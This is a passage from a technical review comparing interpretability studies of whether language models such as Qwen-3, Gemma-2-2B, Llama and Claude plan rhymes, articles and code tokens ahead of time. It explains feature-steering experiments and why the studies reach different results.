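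Qwen-3-14B occasionally has features for a specific upcoming word. In some couplets, a "night" feature is active before the model writes "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features in children's stories, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night", which is planning over a short phrase. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of the outputs stayed coherent, contained the target word and had earlier words changed to fit it.

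### The same couplet in Gemma

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a sparse autoencoder feature as a plan for a later word if it met two conditions. The word must be among the tokens whose scores the feature raises most. Suppressing the feature at an earlier position must also change the next token and at least one other token before the planned word, and remove that word from the output.

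No feature met both conditions at any point in the line. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only when "habit" was the next word. Other features responded to the sound or to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab", and Nainani and colleagues suggest that these two kinds of features combined late to select the rhyme. The phrase "a crunchy habit" fits this explanation, since "crunchy" suits a carrot but not a habit.

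On programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even within one program. In one task it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 because counting starts at 0. A feature promoting "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, so "1" never appeared and the program failed its test.

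This example meets the conditions, but it is not conclusive. Once the model closes the bracket, it no longer writes "1", whatever the suppressed feature stood for. Injecting a feature for "0" would be more informative. If the model kept the comma but sorted by the first element, the feature would be specifying the index the model planned to use.

Nainani and colleagues also compared the model with its base version, which had not been instruction-tuned. The base version solved the problems that needed only improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning. It still planned in some cases, so they conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it.

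### Failed interventions and early commitment

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin tried six ways of redirecting rhymes in Gemma-2-2B without first finding features for the rhyme words. The six methods included steering with the average difference between two rhymes and replacing the whole residual stream at the last token of the prompt. None produced the target word. Average-difference steering did change the answer to a factual question from "Paris" to "Berlin", with a probability of 39 per cent. Jacopin concludes that facts correspond to directions in the residual stream but planning does not.

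That conclusion is too strong. Injecting a transcoder feature also adds a direction to the residual stream, and this worked. With the features for one rhyme suppressed, injecting a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.46. The residual stream at the last token also completely determines the next word by the end of the network, so it must contain the information. The six methods more likely failed because they used the wrong directions, layers or positions. Maar and colleagues steered rhymes with average differences by intervening at the first line's rhyme word. The revised version of Jacopin's paper limits the claim to the six methods tested.

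Jacopin uses "prolepsis" for a pattern in which a model commits to an answer in early layers, attention heads maintain it, and no later layer corrects it. "Early" refers to the order of layers within the prediction of one word, so a model could commit to "around" halfway through its layers without having planned it one token before. Injecting "around" had an effect only at the last token of the prompt, where a model that doesn't plan ahead would select the word.

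A control in Jacopin's later study further weakens the evidence from position. Injecting random directions also had its largest effect at the last token, so a peak there mainly reflects how close that token is to the output. The rhyme features differ from random directions only in having a far larger effect there. This objection doesn't apply to Claude, where the effect was at the line break, several words before the rhyme.

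The April study also reports which heads carry the decision. When Jacopin changed the features, attention shifted most in head 5 of layer 21. This is weaker evidence than Hanna and Ameisen's experiment on five heads in Qwen-3, because a head's attention can change without affecting the output. Hanna and Ameisen altered the attention directly and measured the loss of rhymes.

### Why the findings differ

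The studies differ in their models, their tasks, their definitions of a plan, and the number of features they have to search.

| Study | Model | Features | What the feature stands for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | Candidate rhyme words | Planned-word features in about half of the poems |
| Hanna and Ameisen, articles | Qwen-3 | 163,840 per layer | The coming noun | Reliable at 14 billion parameters, partial at 4 and 8 billion |
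| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | Qwen-3 | 163,840 per layer | Mostly rhyme sounds | Forward planning, little backward planning |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | About 426,000 | A specific later token | Improvised couplet, mixed results on code |
| Jacopin | Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.2 1B | 426,000 to 2.5 million | Rhyme words or groups | Effect only just before the rhyme |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from real differences between models, and size isn't the only factor. Maar and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma-2-9B that responds to words rhyming with "night" and also to the line break after the first line. It is not active at the line break after the second line, where no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the rhyming words but not to the line break. Steering at the line break works in Gemma but not in Llama, which is consistent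 with where the features are active.

The task matters because a model may learn to plan only where planning improves its predictions often enough. English text often requires a choice between "a" and "an", and the noun is usually close. Preparing a whole line of verse is rarer and harder. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training also puts little pressure on models to plan, because a model always sees the correct preceding words. If it fails to predict "an", it still sees "an" before it has to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might increase the pressure, since a poor early choice then affects the text that follows.

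Similar behaviour can also pass one criterion and fail another. Nainani's team require a feature that promotes the exact later word, so a model that prepared for any word ending in "-abit" could fail their test. Hanna and Ameisen allow the plan to be for a sound, so the same model could meet their condition for forward planning.

Finally, researchers can only find features that their dictionary contains. In Gemma-2-2B, Jacopin's smaller transcoder, with about 426,000 features, mostly distinguished groups of rhymes, while the one with 2.5 million had features for individual words. Jacopin later reported that effect sizes also varied by six orders of magnitude between transcoders. A strong or weak effect may therefore reflect the transcoder more than the model. Nainani's team had about 426,000 features, and might have missed an early "habit" feature that a larger dictionary would contain.

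For Gemma-2-2B, however, the case for improvisation is fairly good, and missing features are not the most likely explanation. Jacopin's later study found no concentration of rhyme features at the line break, and replacing the entire activation there, which requires no dictionary, did not redirect the rhyme either. Claude's negative cases have no equivalent check, because Lindsey's team did not report whole-activation patches for the poems in which they found no planned word.
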